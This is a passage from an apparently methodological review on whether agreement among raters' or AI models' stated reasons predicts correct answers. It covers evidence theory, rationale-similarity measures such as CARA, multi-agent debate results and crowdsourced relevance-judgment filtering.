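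Calculating an answer by two different methods gives the same kind of protection. *Reasoning Consensus (2026)* merges the reasoning of several models into a graph of steps, and in one case the graph keeps two independent calculations of the same answer. Suppose that each method gives a wrong result 10% of the time, independently of the other. Repeating one method leaves the error rate at 10% if the fault lies in the method. When two different methods agree, the error rate is at most 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2%, and it is lower if their wrong results sometimes differ. If right answers can be reached in several ways and wrong ones mostly in one, reasons will match more often for wrong answers, as in the third row of the table.

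Chaudhury and colleagues offer some indirect support. They had models compare pairs of their own solutions and measured how evenly the models' preferences were spread across those solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, a more even spread went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.42). They suggest that an even spread meant several plausible solution paths were still in competition. But preferences would also be evenly spread if all five solutions were correct and nearly identical. The correlation also includes questions on which the final answers differed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

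Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe two formal defences of the thesis. One, due to Earman and to Howson and Urbach, starts from a hypothesis H that guarantees two results, E₁ and E₂. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H | E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

After a test succeeds once, a repeat will almost certainly succeed too, so P(E₂ | E₁) is close to 1 and the repeat adds little. A different test is less certain to succeed, so its success adds more. The other defence, due to Horwich, is that varied evidence rules out more of the competing hypotheses.

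Bovens and Hartmann object that a hypothesis rarely guarantees the evidence for it and that the sources of evidence may be unreliable. In their example, a hypothesis initially has a 50% chance of being true. A testable claim holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The testing instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random, 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one such instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while two from independent instruments raise it only to 77%. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that this one is reliable. Using one instrument is better only when instruments are poor. In this model, independent reports about the same claim are always better if an instrument is more likely to be reliable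 than not.

Wang and colleagues' argument for matching reasons has the same structure. A model that makes up its reasons would give a different one each time, so eight matching reasons suggest that it isn't making them up. The argument also has the same weakness, because a bad source may make the same mistake every time. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis (2013)* replaces the random instrument with one that has a fixed bias and finds that independent sources then do better than a single shared one. The table applies both assumptions to Bovens and Hartmann's numbers.

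| How an unreliable source behaves | Two reports from one source | Two reports from independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at random each time | 80% | 77% |
| Always gives the same report | 65% | 77% |

A made-up reason resembles the first row, and a shared misconception resembles the second. Osimani and Landes point out in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. For a panel, it depends on how the panel's errors arise, which only tests on questions with known answers can establish.

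Varied evidence can also count against a hypothesis when it all comes from one source, which matters for panels made of one model. Claveau and Grenier give an example in which a source is 75% likely to be reliable and reports on things that seldom hold even if the hypothesis is true. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report on the same thing leaves it at 79%, but one on a different thing lowers it to 67%, because two unlikely findings in a row make it more probable that the source gives positive reports whatever the facts. Similarly, a model that finds a new and impressive reason for the same answer every time may just be good at defending that answer.

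Such failures are the exception in Claveau and Grenier's model. Testing two things is worse than testing one in 28% of the cases the model allows when the source is shared, and in 18% when the sources are independent. They call the variety-of-evidence thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, used a different measure of variety and also found that the thesis holds in many models but not in general.

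### Compatible and incompatible reasons

Much of the conflict between these arguments disappears once we distinguish *compatible* reasons, which can all be true, from *incompatible* ones, which can't. *Reasoning Consensus* gives an example of compatible reasons, in which some lines of reasoning support an answer directly and others eliminate the alternatives. The variety-of-evidence argument applies to reasons like these, but not to incompatible ones, such as the three drug targets for atropine, because some of them must be false.

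True statements never contradict one another, so a panel whose reasons are all true will give compatible ones, however varied. Every rationale for a wrong answer contains a false claim or a faulty step, and false claims can easily conflict. Incompatible reasons should therefore be more common among panels that answer wrongly, though panels that answer correctly will sometimes give them too, as the atropine panel did. A measure that records only whether reasons match can miss this difference completely. The invented rates below again assume that 13.4% of unanimous answers are wrong.

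| The panel's reasons | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| Differ but are compatible | 45% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Are incompatible | 5% | 30% | 48.1% |

Reasons match for half of the answers in both groups, so simply checking whether reasons match gives an AUROC of 0.50. This check combines compatible differences, which are a good sign, with incompatible ones, which are a bad sign, so their effects cancel out. Ranking compatible differences highest, matches next and incompatible reasons lowest raises the AUROC to 0.69.

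Compatible reasons justify this extra trust only if they could fail separately. Two calculations that start from the same misread number are compatible, but both will go wrong. Each reason also needs some credibility of its own. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) examines this condition in the work of the philosopher C. I. Lewis. If the witnesses in the earlier example had picked names at random, regardless of who was guilty, any number of them could have named Smith without changing the 10% chance that he was guilty.

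The division doesn't help with the first row of the table, where everyone gives the same reason. The panel may share knowledge or a misconception, and comparing the rationales can't show which. Someone has to check the reason itself, for instance by looking up whether atropine blocks the M2 receptor.

Deciding whether reasons are compatible can also require knowledge of the subject. A drug may act on several targets, so "it blocks M2" and "it stimulates beta-1" can both be true of the same drug. They conflict when each is offered as the explanation of how atropine speeds the heart, and a method that compares the sentences without the question could easily miss the conflict.

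## Collecting reasons and measuring whether they agree

To test whether reasons reveal errors, we need a rationale from every panel member and a rule for deciding when two rationales agree. A poor method of collecting or comparing rationales can make us overcount or undercount disagreements.

### What form the reasons should take

Quotations are the easiest reasons to compare. Panel members mark the words that decided their answers, and a program counts how many they marked in common. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement on such highlights using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.84 for judging the sentiment of a sentence, 0.64 for judging its grammar and 0.46 for identifying hate speech. The first two figures are probably too high, because the raters were checking highlights that a language model had proposed.

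Some reasons can't be quoted. A rater who chooses "neutral" because the text doesn't address the point has no words to mark. Missing information of this sort was the most common kind of reason in one of the two datasets that Hong and colleagues studied. Two raters can also mark the same words and draw different inferences from them.

When reasons are sorted into categories, one category can be for giving no reason. Hong and colleagues had one person sort every explanation into eight categories and a second person sort 100 from each dataset. Agreement between the two coders was high, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.79. This shows that coders can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the original raters had the same reasons.

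Sorting explanations into categories loses detail, and the categories partly reflect each rater's habits. One of four raters in the same study relied on background inference in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%. Explanations from raters with such different habits will often fall into different categories whatever the question. Categories also overlap with answers. Explanations that say something is not mentioned mostly accompany the label "neutral", so agreement on that category is partly agreement on the label.

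Free text preserves the most information, but someone has to interpret it. Riedler and colleagues had one researcher decide whether each of 850 pairs of explanations gave the same reason. A second researcher independently judged 101 of the pairs and agreed on 89% of them (kappa 0.74). Some explanations were too brief or generic to classify. Numbered steps avoid part of this work because a program can compare them one by one, and language models produce them easily. For human panels, free text is usually the better choice because researchers can sort it into categories later but can't recover the text from a category.

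### When to ask for them

A panel member can give reasons before or after answering, but only reasons given before the answer can influence it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses both orders to collect a model's answers and explanations for questions about images.

That influence can be large. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing in the role of US residents. When the models gave a brief explanation first, their choices differed from those they made without one in 20.6–35.3% of comparisons. Some choices would have changed anyway, because each response was a new random sample. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a one-sentence explanation made most models' decisions about risk more rational, while a longer mathematical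 one often made them less rational. The decisions of more than half of the models trained to reason before answering changed little.

An error rate measured without rationales may therefore not apply once the panel has to give them. Human raters may also become more accurate when they have to give reasons. The safest approach is to remeasure the rate of unanimous error with the exact instructions the panel will receive when asked for rationales.

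Answers and reasons should also come from the same people. According to Riedler and colleagues, the explanations in the widely used e-SNLI dataset came from people who had not chosen the labels. Such explanations can show why a label might be right, but not whether the original raters agreed on the reasons for it.

Panel members should write their reasons before seeing anyone else's, since matching reasons are weak evidence if one member copied another. Copying is common when models debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), making the agents' first answers more varied had little effect on the outcome of the debate. After three rounds, consensus had reached 87.2% on one benchmark and 82.5% on the other, but accuracy was within two points of what the model achieved by revising its own answers alone. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) finds that agents can converge while losing facts and viewpoints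 they had at the start. If a system depends on debate, it is worth saving the first-round rationales, which the agents write before reading one another's work.

### Five ways to compare two rationales

Suppose that two agents recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat and give these invented rationales. (Bradycardia is the medical term for a slow heartbeat.)

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
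| Step 1 | The patient's slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. | The patient has symptomatic bradycardia. |
| Step 2 | Atropine acts by blocking M2 receptors. | Atropine acts by stimulating beta-1 receptors. |

The first steps mean the same thing and the second steps conflict, so a good measure should detect both facts.

**Word overlap** is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. *Threading the Needle* (2025) applies this formula to explanations. The first rationale has 13 different words, the second has 11, and they share 5, so the overlap is 5 / (13 + 11 − 5), or 0.26. Four of the five shared words come from the conflicting steps. Word overlap doesn't count paraphrases as matches, so the equivalent steps contribute only "the". The overlap can also stay high when the meaning is reversed. "Atropine acts by blocking M2 receptors" and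 "Atropine acts without blocking M2 receptors" have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

**Category coding** would probably count the two rationales as a match, since both rely on how the drug works. Coders who understand the subject can recognize paraphrases well, but the method can't distinguish between two reasons in the same category. Using narrower categories would separate these two rationales but give coders more categories to confuse.

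**Embedding similarity** uses a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more. Many paraphrases have similar embeddings, so the first steps should score well. The second steps probably would too, because both describe a drug acting on receptors.

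Embeddings handle negation poorly. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a sentence about research funding that differ by two unimportant words have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests whether embeddings place the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to a paraphrase than to its negation, and most do not. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) shows that extra training on suitable examples can reduce the problem.

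**Entailment in both directions** uses a model trained on natural language inference to check whether each statement entails the other. The first steps roughly entail each other, so they count as the same reason, but the second steps don't. This test handles negation better than embeddings do. But, as with the BSkyB launch date, it would fail to match two explanations that differ only in detail, such as "Atropine blocks M2 receptors" and "Atropine blocks muscarinic receptors".

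Two compatible reasons usually fail to entail each other, just as two incompatible ones do, so detecting conflict also requires the model's estimate of contradiction. Even that estimate may miss the conflict over atropine, which depends on the question as well as the sentences.

**Step-by-step matching** pairs each step in one rationale with the most similar step in the other and averages the similarity scores. It works even when the steps are in a different order, and it shows where the two rationales diverge. But it depends on one of the other measures to score each pair, so it has that measure's weaknesses. Steps that just restate the question also match easily and raise the average.

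Hong and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same human explanations. In one dataset, pairs of raters gave the same category of reason 76% of the time when all four labels matched and 50% of the time when the labels split three ways. Average word overlap fell only from 35% to 32%, and average embedding similarity from 53% to 48%. The choice of measure can therefore make the same change in agreement look large or negligible. The larger drop for categories doesn't show that they are the best measure, since they overlap with labels.

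### What debate does to reasons

Wang and Yang, whose study supplied the original atropine example, combined three of these methods in a measure called *CARA* (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment). CARA compares only agents that voted for the majority answer. A program splits each rationale into steps and scores every pair of steps, one from each agent:

a(k, l) = −1 if the estimated probability of contradiction exceeds 0.7, and otherwise the cosine similarity of steps k and l.

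Each step keeps its best score. If agents i and j wrote K_i and K_j steps, then

CARA(i, j) = ½ × [(1/K_i) × Σ_k max_l a(k, l) + (1/K_j) × Σ_l max_k a(k, l)].

To score a question, Wang and Yang average over all pairs of agreeing agents, then add 1 and divide by 2 so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

In the atropine example, suppose the first steps have a similarity of 0.90, the second steps 0.85 and the mixed pairs 0.40. If the program detects no contradiction, the average is 0.875 and the final score is 0.94. If it detects the contradiction, the similarity between the second steps becomes −1, so the best match for each is the other agent's first step, at 0.40. The average is then 0.65 and the final score 0.83. A complete conflict over how the drug works therefore lowers the final score by only about 0.11.

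The reported averages suggest that contradictions have little effect on the final score in practice too. On one benchmark, agents working alone had an average similarity of 0.801, which would give a final score of 0.90 with no contradictions. Their actual score was 0.895, although the program flagged 10.4% of matched steps as contradictory. CARA mainly measures similarity, so Wang and Yang were right to report similarity and contradictions separately.

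The main experiment used three agents, all running Qwen 2.5 72B. Each agent answered a medical question alone, read the other two agents' responses and answered again. The questions came from MedQA, which has four options per question, and MedThink-Bench, which has three to ten. In a second version of the debate, the agents had to support every claim with a named ground, meaning a specific medical fact, mechanism or guideline. When they answered again, they also had to say whether they agreed with, disagreed with or wanted to extend the other agents' claims. Each table cell shows the value before debate, then after.

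| Benchmark and type of debate | Similarity of steps | Contradictions among matched steps | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary | 0.801 → 0.787 | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.895 → 0.892 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary | 0.801 → 0.769 | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.896 → 0.881 |
| MedQA, named grounds | 0.835 → 0.912 | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.912 → 0.952 |
| MedThink-Bench, named grounds | 0.836 → 0.914 | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.912 → 0.953 |

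After ordinary debate, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the *consistency illusion*. They suggest that agents delete disputed claims without replacing them with shared ones, and sometimes adopt another agent's answer without its reasoning. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), by contrast, debate made agents' creative work more alike.

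### How far to trust those results

The fall in contradictions after debate may also be misleading, because the figures after debate come from an easier set of questions. CARA can only be computed when at least two agents give the same answer, so it excludes questions without a majority, which tend to be harder. Ordinary debate raised the share of these questions from 0.4% to 15.2% on MedQA and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench. If every matched step on the excluded questions were contradictory, the contradiction rates after debate would be 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench, higher than the 10.8% and 16.1% for a separate group of agents that voted without debating.

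Wang and Yang apply a similar worst case to CARA, giving the excluded questions a score of 0.50, and conclude that the fall in CARA is robust. But low scores can only make debate look worse, so this doesn't test whether the fall is real. A repeat on 100 MedThink-Bench questions with Llama 3.3 70B gives better support. Debate left only 2% of those questions without a majority, and CARA fell by 0.038, more than twice as much as with Qwen. On MedQA, the score after debate did not clearly differ from that of the agents that only voted.

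How well CARA matches human judgment is also uncertain. Three medically trained raters scored how well the reasoning agreed in 50 pairs of rationales. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.93 or above, but with CARA at only 0.26. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.5. Similarity alone did slightly better, at 0.31, so the contradiction check brought no visible benefit. Wang and Yang point out that all 50 pairs had CARA scores between 0.76 and 0.98, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. But CARA also gave high scores, 0.83–0.95, to pairs of agents with different answers, because their rationales used the same medical vocabulary. GPT-4o judged the same pairs and gave them only 2 or 3 out of 5.

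Requiring named grounds made the agents' rationales much more alike, as measured by CARA, and most of the increase remained after Wang and Yang removed the format's labels from the text. But an agent that must respond to another agent's claims will repeat the wording of those claims, which raises similarity whether or not the reasoning improves. On MedThink-Bench, where experts had listed the points that a good explanation should contain, agents that debated with named grounds gave slightly less complete rationales than agents that voted without debating. They covered 85.6% of the points, compared with 88.8% for voting alone and 80.2% for ordinary debate.

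Accuracy did not improve either. On MedQA it was 83.8% for agents that only voted, 84.2% after ordinary debate and 81.4% after debate with named grounds. On MedThink-Bench the figures were 41.5%, 41.5% and 39.1%. These differences could be due to chance, but the results show that instructions can raise agreement on reasons considerably without making answers more accurate.

Wang and Yang did not compare CARA scores for right and wrong answers, and left the relation between alignment and accuracy to future work. Their study therefore provides no evidence that answers with differing reasons are more likely to be wrong.

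Wang and Yang examined 50 right answers with unusually low scores for each system and benchmark. After ordinary debate on MedQA, automatic rules classified 23 of the 50 as having different but non-contradictory reasoning and only 2 as having contradictory reasoning. Wang and Yang treat the 23 as a severe failure, but the different reasons could make the answer more trustworthy if they are sound and independent. Without a matching sample of wrong answers, we can't tell which interpretation is correct.

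### Merging steps into one graph

*Reasoning Consensus* merges the rationales for a question into a single graph. Four models each answer the question three times, and another model breaks the 12 rationales into steps and records which steps support which. A program groups steps with similar embeddings, and a language model checks that the grouped steps make the same claim. The graph shows how the steps support each other, whereas comparing all 66 pairs of rationales would give only a score.

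A fact taken from the question gets a weight equal to the share of rationales that contain it. A later step c gets the weight

W(c) = α(c) × the highest average weight among the sets of premises that support c,

where α(c) is the share of rationales that contain the step. If 8 of 12 contain a step and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or 0.33. The calculation continues up to the final answers, and the answer with the highest weight wins. An answer therefore benefits both from many votes and from reasoning that many rationales share.

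Over seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, this method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same 12 answers. It corrected a wrong vote in 110 cases and overturned a correct one in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was on tied votes, about 5% of the total, where the graph was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. On unanimous votes both methods scored 87.4%, since there was only one answer to choose. The graph could still show that a unanimous answer has weak support, but *Reasoning Consensus* doesn't report whether such answers were wrong more often.

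It does compare right and wrong answers to the same question. When the graph and the vote were both right or both wrong, rationales for the right answer overlapped only 0.8 percentage points more than rationales for the leading wrong answer. When the graph corrected the vote, the gap was 8.4 points, but a gap in that direction is almost guaranteed, because greater overlap is what allows the graph to overrule the vote. Overlap between steps therefore seems to be a weak sign of correctness when votes are split, and these figures do not show whether the same is true when votes are unanimous.

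The result also depended on how well the system recognised matching steps. In one run, the full method scored 69.9% and the vote 68.9%. When embeddings alone decided which steps matched, without the language model's check, accuracy fell to 67.5%. The graph had merged steps with similar wording but different claims, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Using a smaller model to extract and check steps also brought accuracy below the vote, to 68.3%. A poor measure of agreement on reasons can therefore give lower accuracy than ignoring the reasons.

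Even a perfect measure of agreement would give extra weight to a shared mistake. In one medical case, the conclusion correctly identified a birth defect as gastroschisis, but six rationales called it an omphalocele, which made that wrong step look well supported in the graph.

### Checking the measuring instrument

Low agreement on reasons can come from the panel or from the person or program comparing the rationales. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse these two sources. The study originally set out to classify how twelve language models fail at maths problems in eleven languages. Its main category was noticing a necessary part of the problem but later dropping or misusing it. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was correct and which types of failure the working contained.

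Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the models' solutions. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932). On the 142 answers they considered wrong, they agreed with the judge only slightly more often than expected by chance on whether the model had noticed something and then dropped it (50.7% against 45.7%, kappa 0.093).

Beesetty tested whether the category was too vague to use by having a second native speaker of each language review the same 142 answers. The two groups of humans agreed well with each other, so the category was usable and the problem was with the judge. The judge's instructions differed from the humans' in having a broader definition, no example and a request to search for every type of failure. Beesetty then gave the same model the humans' instructions.

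| Raters compared | Answers compared | Kappa on the type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First and second human | 121 | 0.659 |
| First human and judge, original instructions | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second human and judge, original instructions | 121 | 0.094 |
| Second human and judge, original instructions | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second human and judge, humans' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

The last two rows cover the same 106 answers, so new instructions alone raised kappa from 0.147 to 0.636. The figures exclude answers that a rater marked as unclear, which probably makes agreement look better than it was. Counting the answers that the second group of humans marked as unclear as examples of the failure would lower the humans' kappa to 0.467. Both groups of humans also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. The study covers only one category and eight types of maths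 problem, but it still shows that instructions can cause a low kappa.

Beesetty also found that half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one type of failure, and that the program assigned whichever type it tested for first. Changing the order of the tests moved the main category's share of failures from 26.4% to 76.4%. Rationales often contain several reasons too, so letting coders record them all is safer than forcing a single choice.

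The other finding was that the Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem had left out the words saying that certain puppies had spots. The models solved the problem as written, but the judge often flagged them for omitting that detail. When people and an automatic measure disagree about the same few questions, those questions are worth checking.

An unreliable instrument also shrinks any real difference in how often reasons match for right and wrong answers. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that reasons truly match for 80% of right unanimous answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. If the instrument misjudges one pair in five at random, it will record matches for 68% of the right answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and still 50% of the wrong ones. The AUROC falls to 0.59. Someone testing the signal on a small set of questions could easily conclude that agreement on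 reasons doesn't predict correctness.

Before testing whether reasons predict errors, it makes sense to have two people judge whether perhaps a hundred pairs of rationales give the same reason, without knowing which answers are right. If they often disagree, the definition of "the same reason" needs work. If they agree with each other but not with the automatic measure, the measure needs different instructions or a different method. It is best to settle this before comparing results for right and wrong answers, since researchers may otherwise be tempted to keep adjusting the measure until it appears to predict correctness.

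## Testing the signal on human raters

Researchers who compare search engines often pay online workers to judge which web pages answer a given query. Workers frequently disagree, and some click at random. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked each worker to support the judgment by copying two or three sentences from the page. They expected accurate workers to choose overlapping passages, so a worker whose passage resembled nobody else's would be more likely to be wrong.

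*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of this experiment. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged each of 700 pages on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Assessors for TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, supplied the reference labels. The researchers tested whether a majority vote would match these labels more often after a program removed the workers with unusual passages.

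### How the filter works

For each page, the program scores every pair of passages from 0 to 1 by how much text they share. It sets the page's threshold by rounding the highest score down to the nearest 0.1. A judgment stays in the vote if its passage and at least one other have a score that meets the threshold.

Suppose that someone wants to adopt a dog and five workers judge an animal shelter's page. The passages below are invented, and the scores use word overlap. (Kutlu and colleagues report results for a character-based measure and found that word overlap gave similar ones.)

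| Worker | Judgment | Quoted passage | Highest overlap with another worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | Adopt one of our rescue dogs today | 0.86 |
| 2 | Relevant | Adopt one of our rescue dogs | 0.86 |
| 3 | Not relevant | We also rehome farm animals | 0 |
| 4 | Not relevant | The shelter is closed on Mondays | 0 |
| 5 | Not relevant | Our shop sells pet food | 0.10 |

The highest score is 0.86, so the threshold is 0.8 and only workers 1 and 2 remain. The vote changes from 3–2 for "not relevant" to 2–0 for "relevant", the correct label.

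The same rule can overturn a correct majority. Suppose three careful workers call the page relevant, and each quotes a different part of it: the adoption fee, the description of one dog and the application form. Two hurried workers call it not relevant, and both copy the page's opening line. The filter keeps the hurried workers because their quotes match and drops the careful ones, even though their reasons are compatible and together make a better case.

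Workers who pick the same text may still judge the page differently. For a query about identifying a Norway spruce, one worker quoted a description of the tree's height and shoots but chose "probably not relevant". Three others quoted passages that included the same sentences and called the page relevant. The four workers seem to have disagreed about how much information a page needs to count as relevant.

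The filter can't change a unanimous answer, because the workers who remain still agree. The experiment can therefore show whether reasons help settle split votes, but not whether they help identify unanimous answers that are wrong.

### One filter, two opposite results

On the 700 pages, Kutlu and colleagues found that the filter raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 92% to 96% with two categories, relevant and not relevant, and from 84% to 91% with three. The gains were the same when they replaced the majority vote with the Dawid–Skene method, which gives more weight to workers who seem reliable across the whole task. They had chosen the rounding rule in a pilot study on other pages, so they did not tune it to these results.

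*Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) applied the filter to 4,991 pages from a later TREC evaluation. Filtering lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 79.9% to 77.9%, and that of the Dawid–Skene method from 79.8% to 74.9%. The 2020 article calls the evidence for filtering "mixed".

Under a majority vote on two categories, the filter produced a net gain of about 28 correctly labeled pages in the smaller study and a net loss of about 100 in the larger one. Chance alone would rarely produce either change, although the pages are not fully independent because the same workers judged many of them. The studies' designs differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

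| | 700 pages | 4,991 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | TREC 2009, three levels | TREC 2014, six levels reduced to two |
| What workers saw | The live page | An archived copy |
| Choice of pages | Largely random, about half relevant | Weighted sample for ranking search engines |
| Order of work | Queries mixed together | One query at a time |
| Majority vote, two categories | 92% → 96% | 79.9% → 77.9% |

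The 2018 paper also lists a cut in pay from 10 to 5 cents per judgment. But the 2020 article gives 5 cents for the 700-page study too, so pay may not have differed.

The change in order does not explain the lower accuracy. On 370 of the later pages, the majority vote was right 78.1% of the time when workers handled one query at a time and 67.3% when the queries were mixed. But handling one query at a time also concentrated careless work on particular queries. In the larger study, 11.5% of judgments quoted text from another page. For a query about folk remedies for a sore throat, 184 of the 500 judgments were spam. If two careless workers on the same page pasted the same text, the filter would treat them as the most trustworthy pair. A program would catch them by checking whether each passage appeared on the page, without comparing any reasons.

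The instructions may have created false matches too. Some pages depend on images, so workers could enter a standard sentence saying that the text had not helped, which they did in roughly 10% of cases in the 700-page study. If two workers enter that sentence, their overlap is 1, which sets the threshold at 1 and removes every worker whose passage does not exactly match another's.

Workers could justify calling a page relevant by quoting one passage, but those who rightly rejected a page had no obvious sentence to quote, because no single passage can show that the rest of the page doesn't answer the query. One copied a notice about Adobe Flash Player, and others just wrote "N/A". The filter may therefore favour workers who call a page relevant. This would help when workers tend to miss relevant material, but in the larger study, about 70% of the majority's apparent errors were pages that the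 workers called relevant and the TREC assessors did not. Neither study reports the filter's effect separately for relevant and irrelevant pages, so this explanation remains untested.

### Disputed reference labels

The reference labels were also less reliable in the larger study. In the smaller study, one researcher judged 200 of the 700 pages without seeing the TREC labels and matched them 95% of the time with two categories and 88% with three. In the larger study of 4,991 pages, two researchers examined 200 on which the workers' majority had contradicted TREC, and they disagreed with TREC on 48.5%. In about half of these disputes, they considered TREC's label reasonable too. For instance, the TREC assessor for the sore-throat query seems not to have counted home or herbal remedies as folk remedies.

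The researchers chose only pages where the workers and TREC disagreed, so this doesn't mean that half of TREC's labels are wrong. They estimate that they would side against TREC on 47% of such pages, which is about 9% of the whole collection. The filter's net loss was only 2%, so correcting the labels could remove it or turn it into a gain.

In McDonnell and colleagues' pilot study, the workers agreed with one another and with a researcher who judged the same pages, but not with the reference labels. The team analyzed the disagreement closely but never found its cause, and they used a different set of labels for the main study. They suggest that rationales from the original assessors might have explained the disagreement.

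Agreement on answers remained informative in the larger study. The table uses the published counts and treats TREC's labels as correct.

| Workers' vote | Share of pages | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 37.5% | 5% |
| 4–1 | 31.2% | 20% |
| 3–2 | 31.3% | 37% |

The size of the majority has an AUROC of about 0.72 on these figures. Overlap between passages clearly helped in the 700-page study, so it could improve on this, but it could also make a vote worse. Anyone who wants to use such a filter should first test it on their own task, with separate results for each answer.

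### Asking for a reason changes the answer

Asking workers to quote a passage had a larger effect than comparing the passages they quoted. In the 700-page study, a separate group of workers judged the same pages without quoting anything. The table shows how often each group's judgments matched TREC's labels, regardless of the passages' content.

| | No passage required | Passage required |
|---|---|---|
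| One worker, two categories | 65% | 80% |
| One worker, three categories | 47% | 64% |
| Majority of five, two categories | 84% | 92% |
| Majority of five, three categories | 74% | 84% |

Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find a passage makes workers think more carefully and makes random clicking less worthwhile. The gain took little extra time, as workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without.

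The two groups may have differed in other ways, because workers chose their own tasks and, with equal pay for both, some may have avoided the one that looked slower. But experience does not seem to explain the gain. Some of the data was later lost, and in what remained, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% for inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% for experienced ones.

The effect may also depend on the form of the reason. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which asking for free-text justifications did not improve accuracy. A fair test of agreement on reasons therefore has to take one set of answers and measure the accuracy of the panel's vote with and without comparing reasons. Comparing a panel that gave reasons with one that did not would mix the effect of giving reasons with the effect of comparing them.

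Reasons can also help when other people review them. In another version of the 700-page task, one worker gave a judgment and a passage, and four others reviewed both. Their combined vote was right 96% of the time on two categories, matching five independent workers after filtering. The reviewers could check whether the passage supported the judgment, which overlap doesn't measure.

Researchers can also check raters' explanations themselves. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers had to give a label and a short explanation. Reviewers rejected 49.2% of their submissions, and a main reason was the lack of a meaningful explanation. When Kutlu and colleagues read 1,000 judgments on the disputed TREC pages, they agreed with about half, but 27% of those seemed to be right by accident and would count as much as informed answers in a vote. For example, a worker might have chosen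 the right label while quoting a different page.

### Explanations in the raters' own words

Jiang and colleagues found that the words raters highlighted did not explain their labels well without accompanying text. Their natural language inference dataset, LiveNLI, also includes free-text explanations, as does VariErr, a larger dataset for the same task. Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations in both datasets into categories, using a scheme called LiTEx.

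Raters in both datasets often gave different kinds of reason for the same label. Using kappa, Hong and colleagues also found that raters who gave the same kind of reason were likely to choose the same label, while agreement on the label was a weaker predictor of agreement on the kind of reason. Part of this asymmetry comes from overlap between the reason categories and the labels. The comparison did not measure whether the labels were correct.

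LiveNLI does contain a few clear mistakes. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* reports that six explanations on three items showed that the rater had misread the sentences. The explanations showed what had gone wrong, but in every case the rater's label also differed from the other raters' labels, so the labels alone could have signaled a problem.

### Do other raters' approvals reveal errors?

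*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows a larger test. Four trained raters labeled 500 items and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the explanations, including their own, without names. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it approved their own explanation for it.

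In one item, the text describes people who made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The statement is that the Jesuit presence helped convert the inhabitants. One rater chose "entailment" because both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", which seems to be an explanation for another item. All four raters later rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it.

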